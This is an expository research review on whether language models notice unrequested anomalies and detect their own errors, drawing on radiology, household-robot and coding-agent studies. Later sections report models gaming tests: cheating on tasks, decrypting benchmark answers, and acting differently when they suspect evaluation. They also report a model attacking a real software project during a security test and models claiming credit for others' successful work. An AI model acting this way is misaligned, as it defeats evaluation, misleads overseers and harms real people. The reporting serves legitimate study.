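The same person may meet the conditions in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such patchy expertise is normal, so a professional's general reputation is a weak guide to any particular judgment.

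The person's confidence is no better a guide to whether they are right. Wrong intuitions come to mind as effortlessly as right ones and feel the same. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak signs from one unreliable source can feel like strong proof. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

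This is compatible with the finding that nurses' worry predicts deterioration. A feeling can be informative when the person has had a chance to learn, and nurses find out within hours whether a patient got worse. Family doctors have far less to learn from. Only about one in 185 of the Flemish children had a serious infection, and a doctor may never hear what happened to a child who went elsewhere. That could be why the gut feelings of experienced doctors in Flanders were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors, while nurses in the US became more accurate after their first year. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

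Where feedback is poor, an intuition can still be useful as one input to a fixed rule. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe such a rule for ruling out serious infection in children. The doctor checks for a gut feeling that something is wrong, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and, in children aged 1 to 2.5 years, diarrhoea. If none is present, a serious infection is very unlikely. The rule catches 97% of serious infections and correctly clears 87% of other children. In a group like the 3,890 children in Flanders, it would flag about 20 of the 21 with a serious infection and roughly 500 without one.

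## Do language models notice what they were not asked to look for?

Most of the radiologists who searched chest scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla in the scans, although many had looked straight at it. Three studies from 2026 tested language models in a similar way. Each gave a model a task in which it would come across something important that the task did not mention. The models often neither mentioned it nor acted on it.

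Their silence could have at least four causes. The trainee in the sepsis case could have failed in any of these ways:

| Failure | What it would mean for the trainee | How to test a model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Not perceiving | She never saw that the skin was mottled | Ask about the thing directly |
| Not connecting | She saw the skin, the temperature and the bleeding heel but did not put them together | Present the pieces together, without the rest of the job |
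| Not judging it relevant | She saw that the baby was getting worse but did not think it mattered | See whether the model mentions it in its reasoning and then moves on |
| Not reporting | She was worried but told nobody | Compare the model's reasoning and actions with what it tells the user |

The tests are imperfect because a question can repair the failure it is meant to detect.

Research on people has the same difficulty. Experimenters usually ask participants whether they noticed anything unusual, and take "no" to mean that they saw nothing. But in the experiments described in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who denied noticing an object could still, as a group, report its location, colour and shape. They also tended to say they had noticed nothing when they were unsure. Some apparent blindness may therefore be a failure to report.

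### A second finding on the scan

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings to make 64 written radiology cases. One of the dangerous findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest presses on the lungs and heart. Shin gave every case to four models with three different requests, and two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding:

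| Model | Report all significant findings | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule and mention nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

A detailed work-up is an ordinary request, and the models were free to mention anything else. They completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test that graded only the work-up. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenes, probably because the hazards were more obvious.

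Shin then gave 24 of the cases to three larger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow request, but it often used up its output limit before answering, which left only nine usable comparisons for the work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%. Claude still mentioned it in 96% of cases when Shin forbade any other finding or safety warning and told it that mentioning one would count as a failure.

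None of these seven models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The difference between Opus 4.8 and the others is more useful because it suggests that the omission depends on how developers train a model and does not simply disappear as models get larger.

The models could detect the second finding, since they reported it from the same text when the request was open-ended. It was also a single fact, so they did not need to combine separate pieces of information. The remaining explanations are that they did not identify it as relevant to the request, or that they did but left it out.

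Another of Shin's experiments favours the explanation that models leave the dangerous finding out of their answers rather than miss it. With an open request, models mentioned the finding every time. When Shin added one specific question about the nodule, the rate fell almost to zero and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the average answer grew to 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of cases. If the questions had been using up the model's attention, three should have lowered the rate more than one did. For Haiku, at least, the length of the answer seems to have mattered more. The OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero however much they wrote.

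### Were the models only following instructions?

One could reasonably object that a model asked about a nodule should write about the nodule. Shin replies that instructions also cause people to miss the gorilla, since an experimenter has told them to count or search for something else. Shin also cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye after researchers asked them to rule out a cancer.

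This reply is only partly convincing. The ophthalmologists presumably did not know about the iron, whereas a model told to mention nothing else may detect the pneumothorax and leave it out as instructed. Both omissions are dangerous, but the ophthalmologists needed to look more widely, while the model needed to recognise when a finding was serious enough to override the request.

Another weakness of the written cases is that the user's description already mentions the pneumothorax, so a model could reasonably assume that the user knows about it. That assumption is less plausible with images. To test whether the effect extends to vision, Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned either object, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in about half of cases. When Shin asked the four models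 to describe everything in the image, they mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of images that had none, so some of its success with the open request came from a tendency to report objects even when there were none.

A gorilla test on a vision model gave a similar result. *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jonathan Raymond and colleagues put a gorilla into a chest scan and had a model search five cases for nodules. The model mentioned the gorilla in only one of 24 runs. When shown only that slice of the scan, models from the same family named the gorilla every time. The radiologists did slightly better in their own test, but the comparison is loose because 24 runs of one model are much more alike than 24 people.

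Raymond and colleagues also asked models leading questions about the videos afterwards. The models reported a gorilla almost as often for videos without one as for videos with one. Researchers therefore cannot find out what a model noticed simply by asking it later.

### A second model as critic

Shin also tested a critic, a second model that checks the first one's answer. GPT-4o mini had written narrow reports on 24 cases and left out the dangerous finding in all of them. When Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reports and the original descriptions, with instructions to flag any missing critical finding, it flagged all 24.

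On 24 matched cases with no dangerous finding, the critic raised three false alerts (12%). One disputed the follow-up advice for the nodule, and two flagged that the report had not said what was absent or unchanged. None of the three was for a nonexistent disease.

This success is less surprising given that the critic's instructions amount to a request for all such findings, and Sonnet had reported almost every one when Shin made that request. The experiment shows that a second, open question works well when the evidence is short and plainly written, but not that a critic would find something subtle.

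False alerts would also matter more in ordinary use, where dangerous second findings are rare. Suppose that 10 scans in 1,000 have one and that the critic performs as it did in the test. It would flag all 10 and about 124 of the others, so only about one alert in 13 would be correct. A doctor who can dismiss an alert in a few seconds might accept this. But the test had only 24 cases of each kind, so the detection rate and the false alert rate are both uncertain.

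### A puddle that grows between errands

A pneumothorax is there in a single description, but some problems appear only when someone compares observations from different times. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that carries out 24 household errands, such as fetching glasses or finding keys. The agent sees the house through the robot's camera and can message its owner whenever it likes. Each house contained four patterns that nobody mentioned:

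- **A shortcut** led to the item the owner wanted, for example an arrow on the floor that pointed to the right room.
- **The owner's belongings** revealed an interest, such as Harry Potter.
- **A hazard** got worse, for example a puddle that spread towards a power strip.
- **A decoy** changed at random and meant nothing, such as a cat that moved from room to room.

In matched versions of the houses, the researchers kept the same errands but removed the patterns, so any pattern an agent claimed to see there was imaginary. They ran 360 episodes with four recent agents: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

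In the 60 standard episodes with the patterns present, only one owner received a hazard warning, although the hazard was in the camera's view during 51% to 81% of errands, depending on the agent. In that warning, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a puddle near a power strip and advised care, but did not say that the puddle was growing.

The researchers then showed each model three pictures of the hazard in time order, with no errands to do, and asked if there was anything it would tell the owner. Every model said in every trial that the hazard was growing. None said so after seeing only one picture.

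The models could therefore see a puddle grow. But the researchers had made this easier by choosing the three relevant pictures, taking them from one fixed position and asking a question. During the errands, an agent had to pick out the puddle from everything else in the house and compare it with a view from several errands earlier. The picture test is therefore better evidence that the models could perceive the hazard during the errands than that they could connect the views.

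Rahman and colleagues think that the agents kept the observations but did not connect them while they worked. GPT-6.1 Sol later recognised 84% of the patterns on a checklist, yet mentioned only 2% of them in a note to a colleague taking over the job. Giving it a larger memory raised the share it noticed during the errands from 2% to only 7%. The explanation also fits Gemini 4 Argon, which recognised 82%, but it fits Claude Opus 5.5 less well, because that agent recognised only 24% and may have lost the others or never taken them in.

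The shortcuts show that an agent can use a pattern without mentioning it. GPT-6.1 Sol went straight to the right room 23 percentage points more often when the shortcut worked, but it stated the pattern in only 7% of episodes. This resembles the typists whose fingers slowed after errors they did not report. When there was a visible arrow, though, the agent may have followed it without learning that it was reliable. Gemini 4 Argon is a clearer case of not reporting, since it stated the shortcut in its own writing in 67% of episodes but never told the owner.

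Dividing the errands among three robots did not help. Each robot had its own agent, and a fourth agent without a camera coordinated them. The owner received no hazard warnings, and the coordinator received none in any message that the researchers could read (GPT-6.1 Sol's messages were encrypted). As in human teams that divide their work, each robot saw only part of the evidence, and a robot that saw the puddle once had less chance of seeing it grow.

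### What happens when the owner asks for reports

Rahman and colleagues repeated the standard episodes but added a sentence in which the owner asked to hear about any pattern or anything unusual. The table shows the share of episodes with and without that sentence. The last column comes from houses without the patterns.

| Agent | Told the owner about the shortcut | Warned about the hazard | Claimed a pattern that was not there |
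|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 47% | 0% → 13% | 27% → 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% → 93% | 0% → 33% | 67% → 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% → 60% | 7% → 0% | 33% → 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% → 0% | 0% → 14% | 60% → 71% |

In signal detection terms, the request seems to have lowered the agents' criterion for reporting, so they reported more of everything. This was a reasonable trade-off for GPT-6.1 Sol, because its reports of the real shortcut rose far more than its reports of invented patterns. Claude Opus 5.5 also told more owners about the shortcut, but it invented patterns more than twice as often and gave no hazard warnings.

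The hazard column suggests that the agents in the house fail mostly before the reporting stage, when they have to connect several views or decide that the puddle matters. If they had noticed the growing hazards and kept quiet because nobody had asked, the extra sentence should have produced many warnings, but even the best agent gave one in only a third of episodes. In Shin's written cases, by contrast, the problem was mainly reporting, and an open request brought out nearly all the dangerous findings.

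### Solutions in plain view

Agents can also ignore information that would help them do their task. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two sets of programming and command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks such as managing email, it was a command whose documentation said it returned the complete solution.

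The researchers recorded how often three models saw the solution and how often they then opened, ran or requested it. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
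| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

How often agents use the solutions they find depends a good deal on the kind of task. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents mostly ignore them, which is right for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used more than 60% of the solutions they saw.

To find out why agents ignored solutions, the researchers had a language model read what two of the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. On SWE-Bench, the agents never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of the cases where they left it alone. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it without planning to act on it in 45% of such cases. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps but apparently did not judge it relevant, and went on to read the instructions for the phone app.

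On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used what it found in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. Asking the model at the moment of discovery whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised this further, to 53%. On SWE-Bench, giving agents a dedicated editing tool improved their task results but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. The researchers suspect that agents with the tool fall back on a learned routine for using it.

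More reasoning does not always help. It made almost no difference on AppWorld, and when Rahman and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of two agents in the house, the agents noticed about as much as before. Extra reasoning can help an agent examine something it has already picked out, but otherwise it may just go into the errand.

Engländer and colleagues attribute the habit partly to training. In the examples agents learn from, a tool nearly always returns what the agent expected, so agents get little practice at changing a plan when something surprises them. This resembles Kahneman and Klein's point that people need practice and feedback to develop reliable intuitions. Engländer's team tried three ways of training agents to respond to surprises, including removing files halfway through a task and putting them back, but none made the agents use the solutions more.

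### Were the agents refusing to cheat?

Using a planted solution might count as cheating. An agent that left one alone for that reason would have noticed it, judged what it was and shown good restraint.

Restraint probably explains few of the cases in which the models in this study left the solution unused. The language model that read the agents' reasoning found none that suspected a trap, and at most 5% that said they preferred their own approach. It had no separate category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating, so it may have put some of them in other categories. Better evidence comes from a version in which the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, the usual name for a project's instructions. An agent would have no reason to think opening that file was dishonest, yet gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% in the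 original version. Agents also used the solution more often when they reasoned for longer, which we would not expect if scruples were holding them back.

Restraint is a more serious possibility for models from late 2026. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 can notice a shortcut and choose not to take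 it.

Some models have noticed something nobody had pointed out, judged it highly relevant and used it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on a test of finding obscure information online in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

A new model that rarely uses planted solutions could therefore be failing to notice them or choosing not to cheat. Researchers could rule out the second explanation by planting something unexpected that an agent is clearly free to use, such as a colleague's note saying that the task's data file is out of date. Warning an owner about a puddle is not cheating either, so reluctance to cheat cannot explain why the owner of the house was not warned.

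### Missing text and missing events

Experts also notice when something they expect is missing. AbsenceBench, which Shin discusses briefly, tests whether models can detect deliberately removed text. Models are asked directly about the missing text, so a good score shows that a model can find an absence when told to look for one.

A missing-event cue is harder to notice because the text doesn't say that anything is missing. Suppose a contract goes from clause 7 to clause 9 and the user asks only for a summary of the payment terms. To mention the gap, a model has to expect a clause 8, notice that it is absent and decide that the user would want to know. Researchers could easily test this by deleting passages from documents and asking the model about something else. They would also need to include complete documents, to catch models that report gaps whether or not they exist.

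Rahman and colleagues came close to such a test. Their shortcuts were right for the first 13 errands and then pointed to the wrong room on four of the remaining 11. An agent that relied on the arrow would enter the wrong room and not find the item it expected. In the 60 standard episodes with patterns, no agent remarked on this.

The agents also kept following the shortcut. On errands where it failed, GPT-6.1 Sol walked into the wrong room 59% of the time, compared with 34% expected by chance. This may be reasonable, since the shortcut is right on 20 of 24 errands. It is more telling that the agents did not mention the failures, whereas a fire commander who sees no white smoke may continue the attack for the moment but begins to wonder where the fire is.

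### Models that remark on being tested

Recent models mention, without being asked, that a situation looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

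A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), quotes figures from Anthropic's audits, which looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activations as well as its text. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice.

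This is good evidence that models sometimes look beyond the task they receive. A model that remarks on an implausible company name or an oddly convenient password has noticed that something does not fit. It is less clear why Opus 5.5 would do this in an audit and say almost nothing about a spreading puddle. In an audit, the model may already have the frame "this may be a test", which would explain each odd detail, just as the experienced nurse already knew what sepsis looked like. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

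The 96% figure is also only a hit rate. To know how well a model distinguishes tests from real work, researchers also need to know how often it suspects a test when there is none. Such mistakes happen. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

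This looks much like fixation. A model that assumes "it is only a simulation" can explain away almost any sign that the people are real, so it has little reason to question the assumption. The model could also identify the harm when asked, but that judgment did not stop the attack, so failing to perceive the danger was at most part of the problem.

A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand its purpose. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one moved its success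 rate substantially in opposite directions. These models had detected something unusual without identifying it, like the cruiser commander who saw an attack but misjudged what kind it was.

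## Do language models detect their own errors?

The gorilla, the puddle and the pneumothorax were all anomalies from outside the model. Models also make errors in their own answers, and several signals could reveal these errors. A model computes a probability for every token it writes, its internal activations may differ between right and wrong answers, and it can reread its own text. An agent also receives the results of its commands.

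### A surprising word is not necessarily an anomaly

The surprise of a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of about 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1% has about 6.9.

Surprise measures how unusual a text is, not whether it is true, so high surprise is an unreliable sign of error. If a model writes that "the leafy capital of Australia is Canberra", the most surprising word may be "leafy", which isn't an error. If it writes that the capital is Sydney, every word may be fairly likely, because many people make that mistake. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested five small models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The most probable answer was correct for only 29% to 40% of the questions, depending on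 the model.

Models do keep track of surprise internally. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this mainly in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If *H* is the entropy before a token, *S* is the token's surprise and *H*′ is the entropy afterwards, they found roughly that

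(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

where *a* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. Entropy is also the average surprise to expect from the next token, so *S* − *H* is the surprise beyond what was expected. A rare word therefore has little effect where many words would have done, and a large effect where the model was sure of the next one. When the researchers shifted the activations towards higher surprise, the model became less certain about what came next, so the signal affects its behaviour. This is closer to an expert's expectancy than raw probability is, but it is still an expectation about text. A false sentence that the model expected would not set it off.

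### Reading correctness from activations

Researchers train classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. Probes often work well on questions like those in their training set and much worse on others, partly because they learn shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers to one set of questions tend to be long, a probe can do well on that set by measuring length.

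Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found a way to block this. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Correct and incorrect answers each got "True" half the time, so the length of an answer revealed nothing. They trained the probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. The table shows discrimination for one of their three models, Gemma 2 2B:

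| Test questions | Ordinary probe | Probe trained with "True" and "False" |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the training source | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA, often about obscure subjects | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The ordinary probe was slightly better than the new method on familiar questions but barely better than chance on PopQA. The new method did better in five of the six comparisons on unfamiliar questions, though it also used activations from a different point in the text, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, discrimination on unfamiliar questions ranged from only 0.57 to 0.74 across the three models, all small.

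A probe can even learn a rule that gives backwards answers on other kinds of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier given only the wording of each statement. In one case, researchers had trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier got every test statement wrong. The probe was right 7% of the time on one Llama 2 model and 55% on a larger one, so on the smaller model it had probably learned something about the wording. But some readings of truth do transfer, since probes trained on statements about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, where the wording classifier scored 50%. The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers sorted negated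 statements almost exactly backwards, while probes on middle layers handled them well.

Armstrong's team offers a geometric explanation. In two of three small models, the direction in the activations that separated right from wrong answers to science questions was almost at right angles to the direction for common misconceptions, so measuring one would give almost no information about the other. The team first reported that activations held far more information about correctness than the models' own choices did. That claim needs caution, because the team has since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

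A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness. It doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Comparing an answer with an intention

People catch slips by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. Anthropic's 2025 introspection experiments tested whether Claude models can do the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident.

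The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" did not fit. To check, Lindsey added the activation pattern that represents bread to the model's activations for the sentence, before the planted reply. The text had not changed, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern for some other word had less effect, and adding the bread pattern after the reply did not have this effect. So the model was at least partly comparing the reply with a record of what it had been about to say.

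G. and Lindsey found out when a model compares its answer with its apparent intention. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and began its answer for it with "Haggis is". When the model was asked to judge whether someone had planted that beginning, it gave "yes" a probability of 56% to 99% across five topics. They then replaced its stored activations for the original request with those from a request to describe haggis, so that the apparent intention matched the answer. The probability of "yes" fell below 1% for four of the five topics. The reverse swap could make the model judge that an answer it had written was planted.

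The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with its intention only when it has to give a verdict, whereas people often feel a slip as they make it. The part of the activations that tracks surprise played no role in the verdict. As with the typists, one process affected how the model continued and another produced its report.

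Checking an answer against the intended answer also has the same limit in models as in people, because it can't catch a mistake in the intended answer itself. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" will match the intended one.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models by planting text that contradicted their usual preferences, for example between independent and blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the text as planted in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was placed, and never identified its own text as planted. More thorough questioning raised the rate for planted reasoning to 95%, so the low figures are partly due to how the researchers asked.

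When the researchers invented an earlier answer, Opus 4.5 also went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases without recognising the planted text. In 4%, it recognised the text but went along with it. In software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, much as the typists took credit for the program's corrections.

### Introspection, or a sense that something is odd?

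In another experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this with two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of injections but never named more than 14% correctly. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Like the captain in the house fire, the model could detect that something was wrong without identifying it.

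Some of those detections may only reflect a general tendency to say yes. At one of the best settings, an injection also led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that setting, so this tendency does not explain the whole effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They told models in the prompt that the models were obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", they still could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may simply be sensitive to anything irregular.

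That would undermine claims about introspection, but it matters less for self-monitoring. A nurse's unease is useful even if she can't say whether it came from the baby's skin or the chart. The bigger problem is that the injected thoughts and planted words are deliberately bizarre. If a model has learned a wrong date, its activations might look normal when it states that date, and these experiments do not test for that.

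Models may also detect more than they report. When the models Lederman and Mahowald tested answered that they had not noticed an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection. The final layers then suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar weakening in three models.

### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

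None of this shows whether models correct mistakes in practice. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. For example, the model might appear to have just written that 1 + 1 is 3, or the user might suggest it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own text) / (share corrected in the user's text)

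A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's text, but 28% when it is in its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answered without first reasoning at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models could correct many of the errors when they were in the user's text, but did not correct them in their own.

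Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often three models recovered from a planted error and reached the right answer:

| Model | No prompt | "Wait" added | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical training answers for ordinary models contain no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples from reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the test problems were about mathematics and almost none of the training examples were.

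Every item in this benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark does not penalize a model for treating every answer as wrong. In ordinary use, "Wait" could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites evidence that self-correction sometimes has this effect, and argues that models should review their work in a separate session, where it no longer appears as their own.

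Planted errors also make the problem look easier to solve than it is. When Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and showed them to the same models as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. For many of the errors they missed, the models may not have known the right answer. Attributing an error to another speaker or prompting a model to reconsider can help it use what it knows, but neither gives it new knowledge. This fits analyses cited in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which found that a model's self-knowledge limits how well it can correct itself.

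### Which answers would a model take back?

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer in five of the areas, the model had to keep or withdraw it and indicate whether it would bet on being right. The main score is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer therefore scores zero.

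| Model | Average score, in percentage points | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | +14.6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | 6 |

Several of the more accurate models were poor at picking out their errors. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and error detection as largely inverted, but accurate models make few errors, so their error-detection scores can depend on a handful of answers. Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of the 88 questions about numbers right, so its error-detection score of 93 points in that area depends on two wrong answers. Without that area, its average would be about 26.

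The score also mixes sensitivity with the criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers. It may have been unable to tell which ones were wrong, or have detected signs of error that were too weak to make it withdraw an answer.

The clearest failure was on six trick questions. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. At least on those questions, the models' willingness to bet did not help identify their errors.

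### Predicting success before starting

In the sixth area, models had to choose one of three options before answering. They could answer directly for full credit if right and none if wrong, ask for a hint and try for half credit, or decline for a quarter. If a hint always leads to the right answer, a model should answer directly when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, otherwise ask for a hint, and never decline.

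Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 98.6% of questions. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the model did not adjust its strategy, even though it was good at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards. But Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was a good policy overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints on 13.9% of questions and earned 80% of the credit. To find out which model predicted its own success better, researchers would need to know whether Haiku asked for hints on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

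Agents face a harder version of this task because they have to predict whether a long series of steps will work. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. An agent could therefore be justifiably confident in each step but overconfident about the whole task. The battery's short questions don't test whether agents account for the way errors accumulate. More generally, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on models' self-assessment, with some studies reporting reflective behaviour and others concluding that models cannot yet give useful confidence judgments.

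### Do models get stuck on their own text?

The self-correction blind spot is often a simple failure to check, although it resembles fixation. Fixation involves explaining away contrary evidence, and a model that stops after "1 + 1 is 3" has not received any.

Models can also build on an error. Tsui cites earlier work in which a model that had made a false statement tended to continue in agreement with it. Experiments by G. and Lindsey suggest a possible mechanism. Each of the five models they compared predicted its next word with more certainty when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question. Text that is predictable to a model makes its next-word predictions more certain, which in turn makes the words it writes more predictable. G. and Lindsey did not test whether this makes false claims harder to correct, and a model could predict its next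 word with high certainty but still reverse a claim a sentence later.

Long reasoning gives a model more chances to revise its answer. In Tsui's tests, one reasoning model based on Llama 70B corrected errors planted in its own output slightly more often than errors in a user's message on two of the three sets of problems. But Liu and colleagues describe research in which reasoning models reinforced their errors through poor reflection, such as repeating the same flawed step. These findings are compatible, because reflection can repair an error if it brings in something new, such as a second method of calculation. A model that repeats the same argument from the same false assumption is more like a surgeon who keeps looking at the wrong duct from the same angle.

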